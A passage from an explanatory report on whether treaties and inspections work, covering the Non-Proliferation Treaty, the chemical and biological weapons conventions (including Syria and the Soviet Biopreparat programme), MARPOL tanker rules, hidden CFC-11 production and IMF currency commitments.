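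The difficulty is a selection effect, since states with no interest in nuclear weapons have the least reason to stay out of the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated from its circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

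Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that the chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% for members. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with about 11% of the members.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb will try to hide its intentions. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and in any year 10% of the states that secretly want nuclear weapons pursue them, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures would still appear if 65% of non-members and only 7% of members secretly wanted nuclear weapons. A gap that wide seems unlikely between states that are alike in the characteristics researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests also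 indicated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though smaller differences could still have exaggerated it.

The data are also limited. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle with this kind of data.

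Even if treaty membership has a real effect, inspections may not be the cause. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards as part of the treaty, so comparing members with non-members cannot separate the effect of inspections from the effects of the promise itself, access to civilian technology or pressure from allies.

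## The chemical and biological weapons conventions: similar bans with and without inspectors

Two other treaties make it easier to separate the effect of inspections from that of the promise. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each forbid members to develop, make or stockpile a whole class of weapons. Nearly every country has joined both, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Because many of the microbes and chemicals used in these weapons also have peaceful uses, both treaties ban them by purpose and quantity, and let members keep what they can justify for medicine, industry or protection.

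### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has about 500 staff, carries it out. Each new member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check the declaration against what they find and then watch the destruction.

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia had nearly 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, largely because burning or neutralising old shells safely is slow and expensive. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared agent.

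The OPCW also inspects civilian industry, because a factory that makes ink or pesticide may be able to make ingredients for weapons. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. The first covers weapons agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may keep no more than a tonne of these for research and protection. The second includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ink and which can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals.

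In a normal year inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, so the average plant has about a 5% chance of a visit. Even if inspectors never missed anything, those odds would deter only a state that stood to lose at least nineteen times what it could gain. Inspectors improve the odds by going more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. They can set their instruments to report only the listed chemicals in a sample, without revealing a company's other secrets.

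### The inspection nobody asks for

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If a member suspects that another is hiding something elsewhere, it can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in that country, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can then take up to 108 hours to let them in, which makes five days in all. The inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. Once they are inside, the government may cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons, an arrangement known as managed access.

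No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused several members of cheating. The accuser would take most of the risk. A request might expose its spies, and the host might use the five days to clear the site. If the search found nothing, the accuser would also find it much harder to convince anyone else, even if it still had good reason to be suspicious.

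### Syria under inspection

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll at roughly 1,400. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Joining therefore revealed little about whether Syria intended to comply, since a government that meant to cheat would also have signed to avoid being bombed.

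Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed them all by June 2014, during a civil war, and an American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. Inspectors later verified the destruction of every declared chemical and all 27 declared production plants.

The attacks continued, and from 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped containers of chlorine. The convention's schedules do not list chlorine because towns everywhere use it to treat water. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but no inspectorate could have removed it from the country. In April 2017 an air attack with sarin, which Syria was supposed to have given up, killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun.

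OPCW investigators could at first say only whether an attack had taken place. A joint team with the UN began to name those responsible in 2016. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two. Russia ended the team's mandate with a Security Council veto in November 2017. No member has a veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 a large majority voted to give the organisation its own investigation team. In 2020 this team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. It later blamed the air force for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people at Douma in 2018.

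The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places that had supplied the Latamenah attacks. Syria did neither. In April 2021 members suspended its right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Newsday (2026) notes that no member had received such a penalty before. Losing these rights was a small loss for a government fighting to survive. By then investigators had shown who was using the weapons. The main problem was now that other governments could not agree on a penalty that would have hurt the Syrian government.

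The inspectors had also known for years that Syria's declaration was flawed. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 gaps and contradictions that they had reported since 2014, only seven of which had been resolved. The rest concerned potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. As in Iraq, inspectors could identify gaps in the declaration but could not find what was missing.

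### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the inspectors access. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of them, interviewed former weapons experts and collected dozens of boxes of documents. They found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. They also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, which the Syrian army is investigating.

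That month a team found more than 70 undeclared bombs and rockets in the north and centre of the country, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Abdulghany (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type that had hit Ghouta, UN Geneva (2026) reported. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

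The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026. Under the original terms of the suspension, Syria first had to do everything the Council had demanded in 2020, and by May it had not completed any of those steps. But members had voted in November 2025 to let the Council take partial progress into account. Syria's new government gained from helping inspectors find weapons and had no reason to protect Assad's secrets, whereas Iraq had found in the 1990s that each new admission prolonged the sanctions against it.

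Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for Syria's state news agency that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. They had last verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria in 2014. In early November they identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using the weapons.

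### Why the biological ban had no inspectors

Diplomats originally discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, since a ban on them looked easier to negotiate. President Nixon gave up America's offensive programme the next year, after advisers told him that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States doubted that anyone could verify a ban, but it was willing to sign one since it had already given up its own programme. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory in any case.

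The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. According to the signalling argument, membership could not show which states were trustworthy, because it placed almost no burden on a state that cheated and carried little risk of a penalty.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the first day and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that made real vaccines and medicines as cover for research on anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and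 the convention had no inspectors who could have told them otherwise.

The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, but the experts saw enough to be sure that Pasechnik was telling the truth.

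Alibek joined a return visit to the United States that December. He left convinced that the American programme had ended, and emigrated there the following year. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to hold further visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

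The admission came seventeen years after the convention entered into force. The 1991 visits were short and no treaty provided for them, but they informed both sides. Experts who knew where to look could recognise a weapons programme, and a Soviet official who saw abandoned American plants could tell that the United States was not running one.

### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have given the biological convention its own inspectorate. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared their most sensitive laboratories and production plants, accepted random visits to some of them, and allowed investigations when another member accused them. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose drug companies' trade secrets and research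 on defences against germ weapons.

That September, the press reported that American officials had secretly built a small plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment and used it to grow harmless microbes, to learn how easily someone else might make anthrax. The project suggested that a small germ factory could be very hard to spot. It was also the sort of work that a government might not want to explain to inspectors.

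Talks on verification have been largely stagnant since then, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which compares the Biological Weapons Convention to a gentleman's agreement. The convention has a permanent staff of about four. Its members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. The exchange is a *confidence-building measure*, a step meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting what anyone can do. Many governments do not send a report, and nobody checks the ones that are sent.

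Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, with verification as one of seven subjects. The group has to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that it had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed about export controls. CBW Events (2026) reports that most delegations broadly supported the draft and that the recent objections came from Iran and Russia. The group works by consensus, so their objections are enough to block the draft.

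President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, complained that he gave no detail. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software might help members compare the information they already share, but it cannot create a right of inspection they have not agreed to.

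### Vaynman and Volpe's explanation

The technologies themselves may be one reason for the difference. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features determine how much this hinders arms control.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state can convert it from one use to the other. When military and civilian activity are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs closer monitoring. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. If use is widespread, an inspector checking one item can learn about many others, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off.

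Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which gives 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Use of the technology | Expected result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to a treaty | 2, including long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Treaties with limited inspections or none | 16, including warships and aircraft |
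| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Treaties with intrusive inspections | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" with no workable treaty | 5, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one group to another. Coe and Vaynman credited better spy satellites for the superpowers' success in limiting long-range missiles in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to identify. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites as for missiles, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, but Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. An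 American intelligence estimate from 1971 describes these physical differences at length.

By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s both armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much, which are the two problems the theory predicts.

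The theory fits chemical and biological weapons less neatly. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology as narrow because only specialised military units use the weapons, although the civilian chemical industry is enormous. They note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. They classify biotechnology as widely used, but they also describe biological weapons as used by specialised units and biotechnology as having a huge civilian industry, which would put it in the same group as chemical technology.

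They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory, because they consider a treaty nobody can verify to be flawed. That is reasonable as a judgement of the convention, but it means that no number of unverified treaties in the dead zone would count against the prediction.

Distinguishability alone may explain more of the contrast. An army that wants to use gas on a battlefield needs hundreds of tonnes of it, along with plants, shells and storage depots. But bacteria that double every hour would grow from one milligram to about a kilogram in 20 hours, given enough nutrients (2²⁰ is roughly a million). A state could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and grow another afterwards, so inspectors would learn very little from the kind of bookkeeping used in nuclear inspections.

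Even so, a large biological programme leaves traces. UNSCOM became suspicious partly because Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow microbes, though its hospitals needed less than a fifth of a tonne a year. UNSCOM had far greater powers than any government is likely to accept by treaty, and Iraq still did not admit to the programme until 1995.

### Whether inspectors explain the better record

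The strongest evidence for inspectors is that they verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, while nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what happened to the Soviet Union's biological weapons. But the two largest owners of chemical weapons already wanted to get rid of much of their stockpiles. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Chemical weapons are also of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits. This is a selection effect, since states accepted inspection of weapons they did not greatly value. Inspectors may still have helped both governments eliminate their stockpiles completely, because each could see that the other was doing the same.

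The two treaties also come from different periods. In 1972 Moscow refused foreign inspectors for any kind of weapon, so the biological convention would probably have had none even if germs had been easy to count. By 1993 the Cold War was over, and the INF Treaty had made inspections familiar. The failure of the biological inspection protocol in 2001 is better evidence than the 1972 convention that inspections are harder to arrange for biological weapons, because by then the political obstacles were lower. But European governments with large drug industries were ready to accept the protocol, so a different American administration might have accepted it too.

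The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a worse record on use in war than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. Syria used chemical weapons many times after it joined the chemical convention, while no international investigation has confirmed a biological attack in war by a member of the 1972 biological convention. Part of the reason may be that chemical attacks are easier to detect. Sarin kills within minutes and leaves residues that a laboratory can identify, whereas a germ attack can pass for a natural outbreak. The Soviet Union maintained for thirteen years that tainted meat had caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded, which makes the chemical convention's record look worse.

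Russia is a more useful comparison, because it joined and broke both conventions. It hid its entire biological programme but could not do the same with its chemical weapons, and destroyed nearly 40,000 tonnes of them in front of inspectors. Yet in March 2018, less than six months after that destruction was complete, a former Russian spy in England was poisoned with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain blamed Moscow. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies responsibility for both.

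Syria's experience was similar. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept enough for further attacks, though none killed nearly as many people as the Ghouta attack had. The threat of American air strikes was partly responsible for that, because Syria would not have let the inspectors in without it. In both countries inspectors probably made it much harder to keep a large arsenal but did not stop the government from keeping a small one.

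A small stock can be enough to restart a biological weapons programme. Inspectors would have had a fair chance of noticing the Soviet programme, which had dozens of sites and thousands of scientists who might talk, but they would have a much poorer chance of noticing a single laboratory like the one in Nevada.

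## Oil pollution and ozone treaties: rules whose breach can be seen

Pollution can be hard to trace. A tanker captain can pump oil into the sea at night, far from land, and a factory can leak a colourless gas that nobody nearby will notice. Yet two successes against pollution did not depend on an international inspectorate. Governments found an anti-pollution rule that tanker owners mostly obeyed, and in 2018 scientists found strong evidence that somebody was making the banned gas CFC-11.

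### Oil in the ballast water

An empty tanker rides too high in the water to sail safely, so after a delivery its crew filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out others. The water picked up oil left on the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next port. Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts this residue at about 0.4% of the cargo, but that came to 400 tons on an average voyage and at least a million tonnes a year for the world's tankers, about twice as much as accidents spilled. The oil killed seabirds and fouled beaches, though scientists disagreed about how much lasting harm it did to the oceans.

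Dumping was the cheapest way to get rid of the residue. Countries with large shipping industries had little interest in stopping it, and those that most wanted clean coasts had little power over foreign ships. Governments first agreed on limits in 1954. The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973* (1973), usually called MARPOL, aimed to end deliberate oil pollution. It sets three limits on what tankers discharge and a separate rule about their equipment.

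| Rule | How officials could detect a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in specially protected areas | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detected it |
| No more than 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state where the ship was registered |
| No more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on one ballast voyage | Inspection at the port where the ship next loaded oil | Courts of either state |
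| Approved ballast tanks or washing equipment | Inspection during construction or in any port | Courts of the state that detected it, or port officials, who could detain the ship |

The limit on the whole voyage was the strictest. A tanker with room for 100,000 tons of oil could discharge less than 7 tons, instead of the 400 it might have dumped before. If every captain had obeyed, this limit alone would have ended nearly all oil pollution from tankers.

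Many captains ignored the discharge limits because hardly anyone could observe what they discharged. A patrol aircraft had to find the ship while it was pumping, and even then the aircraft's crew could see a slick but could not easily measure litres per mile. Inspectors at the loading ports had better evidence, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly washed its oil into the sea. But oil-exporting countries had little reason to delay a customer's ship to protect another country's beaches.

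Careful handling could save about $17,000 worth of oil on each voyage, but independent tanker owners had less reason to avoid dumping it because it belonged to someone else. Oil companies supported the strictest limit partly because it would make these owners keep the oil on board.

### Equipment that port officials could see

The equipment rule covered two technologies. *Segregated ballast tanks* hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. *Crude oil washing* means cleaning the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, which leaves much less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other. Those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

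Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit. Most shipping states objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea just as well for less money. They accepted the tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. The two rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and shipowners and captains had strong economic reasons to break both. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to how governments designed the rules. His comparison avoids the selection effect that complicates studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The industry had preferred the discharge limits, so its preferences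 cannot explain its greater compliance with the equipment rule.

A captain could break a discharge limit alone, but an owner who wanted a tanker without the required equipment needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a private body that certifies the construction and condition of ships) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. Any of them could see before the ship first sailed that the equipment was missing. In *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, a companion article, Mitchell (1994) concludes that the rules succeeded by preventing most violations and deterring the rest.

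An owner who got past these checks still had to worry about port inspectors. Suppose a tanker makes 20 port calls a year, with a one-in-twenty chance at each call that inspectors check its equipment. If the equipment is missing, they have a 64% chance of discovering this within a year and an 87% chance within two. An illegal discharge is harder to catch because it is over in hours, and a patrol that arrives a few days later may find nothing. Port officials could also detain a ship at once, without waiting for a court in its country of registration. Each day in port cost the owner money, so the penalty became larger as well as more likely.

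Some owners would have installed part of the equipment anyway. Barker and Allsop, in *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, explain that crude oil washing saved time, left less oil behind after a delivery and stopped sludge from building up. Because it needed no separate ballast tanks, it also did not reduce the weight of cargo a ship could carry. Compliance on older tankers, whose owners could choose this method, is therefore weaker evidence for Mitchell's argument than compliance on newer ones, which had to have the expensive separate tanks.

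American power is another possible explanation. In a conference paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution*, Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States. The United States cared much more about the environment, had more influence over other countries, and could learn from more than fifteen years of failed policies. American leadership helps explain why governments adopted the equipment rule despite the industry's objections. It explains less well why owners obeyed that rule more than the discharge limits, because the United States could press for both. If American officials pressed harder on equipment, one likely reason is that they could check it.

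### A banned gas in clean air

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, the gas releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family of chemicals that includes CFC-11, and production was supposed to end everywhere by 2010. Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006.

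CFC-11 emissions could not stop at once, because about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas remained in old foam and equipment in 2008 and was slowly leaking out. Emissions should have declined as this store ran down, but Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen.

Most of the team worked for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had been measuring CFCs for more than two decades. Staff at 12 remote sites filled pairs of flasks with clean air about once a week and sent them to laboratories in Colorado. Automatic instruments at some of the sites took further samples several times a day.

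Sunlight and chemical reactions remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Without emissions, its concentration would have fallen by 4 or 5 parts per trillion a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 2.1 a year, because leaks replaced some of what was removed. By 2015–2017 the annual fall had slowed to 1.0. The difference in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most emissions originate, and the Southern Hemisphere had meanwhile grown by half.

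Using a simple model of how the gas moves and breaks down, Montzka's team converted these changes into emissions:

| Period | Estimated emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s (peak) | about 350,000 |
| 2002–2012 | 54,000 ± 3,000 |
| 2014–2016 | 67,000 ± 3,000 |
| Rise between the last two periods | 13,000 ± 5,000 |

The slowdown might have had a natural cause, because winds high in the atmosphere vary from year to year and affect how quickly the gas reaches the altitude where sunlight destroys it. But when the team ran more detailed models with constant emissions, the modelled concentration fell faster than the measured one after 2012, and the modelled gap between the hemispheres did not widen. The team concluded that changes in the winds could account for at most half of the apparent rise in emissions.

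Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to start leaking about twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. If demolition was releasing CFC-11 from foam, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, whose buildings contained most of it, but American emissions had been falling. Chemical plants sometimes make CFC-11 by accident, but probably not much, and they would be expected to capture most of it. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was unreported new production.

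Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that CFC-11 had begun to come from eastern Asia. Polluted air from that region reaches the observatory in autumn, carrying two other industrial chemicals, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane. Levels of these two had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall closely with them only after 2012.

Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist outside the team, told the Associated Press (2018) that the source was "rogue production" that would threaten the ozone layer's recovery if it continued. The industry group EFCTC, which had an interest in playing down the problem, replied that the extra gas added only about 1% to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and would not significantly affect recovery. Montzka's team had calculated that the extra emissions slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere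 by about 22%. The two figures are compatible, because a small addition to a large stock can still noticeably slow its decline. But the 1% figure leaves out any new gas trapped in foam, which would leak out for decades. If foam makers were using the gas, as a press report mentioned by EFCTC suggested, production was probably larger than the rise in emissions.

Matthew Rigby, a member of the team, later wrote in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that further data supported the finding. Studies then traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell afterwards. The timing suggests that exposure helped to stop the production, but does not prove it.

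### Dai's theory of who monitors

The Montreal Protocol's own institutions were poorly placed to find the hidden production. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, notes that the protocol's implementation committee could only receive, consider and report on what governments submitted. Treaties commonly relied on governments' own reports. Dai cites an American government survey of seven environmental treaties in which only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. The International Maritime Organization, which administers MARPOL, had only twice done more than copy and circulate governments' reports.

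Dai asked why some treaty organisations have inspectors while others do little more than collect paperwork. Dai found that the answer depends on whether the people harmed by a violation can notice the harm and tell who caused it, and on whether their own government wants to protect them. Together, these two conditions predict who will do the monitoring.

| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims cannot easily detect a breach |
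|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Victims and their governments, as in trade | A treaty organisation, as with nuclear safeguards |
| **Their government has little interest in protecting them** | Victims and campaign groups, as in human rights | Campaign groups, as with many environmental treaties |

In trade, an exporter that meets an illegal barrier knows at once which country is responsible and can ask its own government to complain. A secret bomb programme does not harm its potential victims until it is too late, so they cannot warn others in time. But these potential victims are other states, which have strong reason to protect themselves and so are willing to pay for inspectors.

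Environmental treaties often lack both advantages. People cannot feel the ozone layer getting thinner. They can see oil on a beach but may not know which ship it came from. Governments want protection from foreign pollution but also want to spare their own industries the cost of complying, so they give treaty organisations little money or authority. Dai therefore warns against proposals to copy the inspections used in arms control. Campaign groups do some of the monitoring instead, and some have larger budgets than the treaty secretariats. Greenpeace, for example, caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But such groups choose their own targets and may care more about publicity than about a complete record.

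The equipment rule for tankers shows that governments can make a breach easier to detect by changing what they forbid. Nobody could tell from a patch of oil which captain had dumped it, but an inspector who found a ship without the right tanks could identify its owner. The rule worked because inspectors could see the equipment and because segregated tanks kept ballast water clean whether or not anyone was watching. Crude oil washing prevented pollution less reliably, because a crew could have the equipment and not use it. Proposals to monitor AI training by counting chips follow similar reasoning, since developers need large numbers of them.

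The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also chose a convenient target by limiting the production of CFCs, which takes place in chemical plants, instead of trying to police leaks from millions of refrigerators and foam panels. By 2010 the ban on producing CFC-11 was almost total, which made the later evidence easier to interpret. If some countries had still been allowed to make large amounts, a rise in emissions might have come from legal factories.

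The discovery of the hidden production fits Dai's theory only in part. The theory correctly predicts that the treaty organisation would not find the violation, but it gives the main role to campaign groups. Scientists at a government agency found it, using a network already set up to study the atmosphere. They did not need the Protocol's permission to sample the air, and no country could stop them by refusing a visit. Such outside monitors are valuable, but treaty designers cannot count on having them for every problem.

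### Why arms control is harder

Governments had much less at stake in these cases than they do in arms control. A state that allows some illegal foam production does not put its neighbours at risk of invasion. By the deterrence condition given earlier, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter a state that would gain 1 by cheating undetected and lose 9 if caught, but the chance must be much higher to deter a state from building a valuable secret weapon.

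Complying was also fairly cheap. Foam makers could use other chemicals, and tanker owners could keep carrying oil once they had paid for the new equipment. A state that gives up a nuclear weapon, by contrast, may have no substitute it trusts as much. The cheats were also probably private businesses, which a government can punish without giving up anything it values. When a government runs the forbidden programme itself, as Iraq's and the Soviet Union's did, exposing the programme does not give it a reason to stop.

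The transparency–security trade-off that mattered so much in Iraq hardly arises with oil pollution and ozone treaties. Inspectors on a tanker learn little that could help an enemy, and scientists who sample air in Hawaii never enter the suspected country.

Atmospheric monitoring was also slow and could have missed a smaller violation. CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012, but Montzka's team did not publish its finding until May 2018. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for five years comes to 65,000 tonnes, less than 5% of what had remained in old foam and equipment in 2008, so the delay did limited damage. The measurements had an error equivalent to 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes of emissions a year, so a single plant leaking 1,000 tonnes would have been hard to detect. In arms control, a five-year delay could give a state time to build a bomb, and one hidden plant could be enough to make it.

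## Currency and human rights treaties: does joining change behaviour or reveal it?

Mitchell avoided the selection effect by comparing two rules that applied to the same tanker owners. Few treaties allow such a comparison, so researchers usually struggle to tell whether a treaty improved its members' behaviour or merely attracted states that already meant to comply. Political scientists have debated this question most thoroughly for a currency rule, for which they have decades of yearly records.

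### The IMF's rule on payments abroad

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict current payments, such as those for imports or for interest on foreign loans. If a factory owes a foreign supplier dollars, the authorities must let it obtain them. A government whose own dollars are running out will be tempted to refuse. Members cannot take the promise back once they make it, but they can put it off for as long as they like, and only about half had made it within 31 years of joining the IMF.

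The IMF publishes each country's restrictions but seldom punishes a breach. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that investors and traders punish breaches by taking their business to countries that keep their word. If so, signing constrains a government, because it would lose its reputation if it later restricted payments.

Simmons tested this on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations and other members in 76%. Much of that gap reflects economic differences, since rich countries with steady trade need restrictions less. Simmons controlled for growth, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, and how long a country had gone without restrictions. In a typical case, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87% for a country that had not signed and 69% for an otherwise similar one that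 had. The 18-point difference rose to about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and vanished after six years, when few countries of either kind were likely to reimpose restrictions.

Some signatories routinely broke the promise. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years of the study, and El Salvador did so in 27. Countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to break the rule, which suggests that the IMF was not using its loans to enforce it.

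### Reform before signature

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and found that countries tended to change their policies before they signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signature. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This fits the IMF's practice, in which staff first press a government to remove restrictions and usually urge it to sign only when most of them are gone.

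Controlling for economic conditions cannot remove this problem if something nobody has measured, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, causes both reform and signature. Von Stein therefore built a model that jointly estimates which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments and which non-signatories do. If a country signs although its trade figures make that unlikely, and also restricts payments less than those figures predict, a hidden cause may explain both. Among signatories, the correlation between the unexplained parts of signing and restricting was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments.

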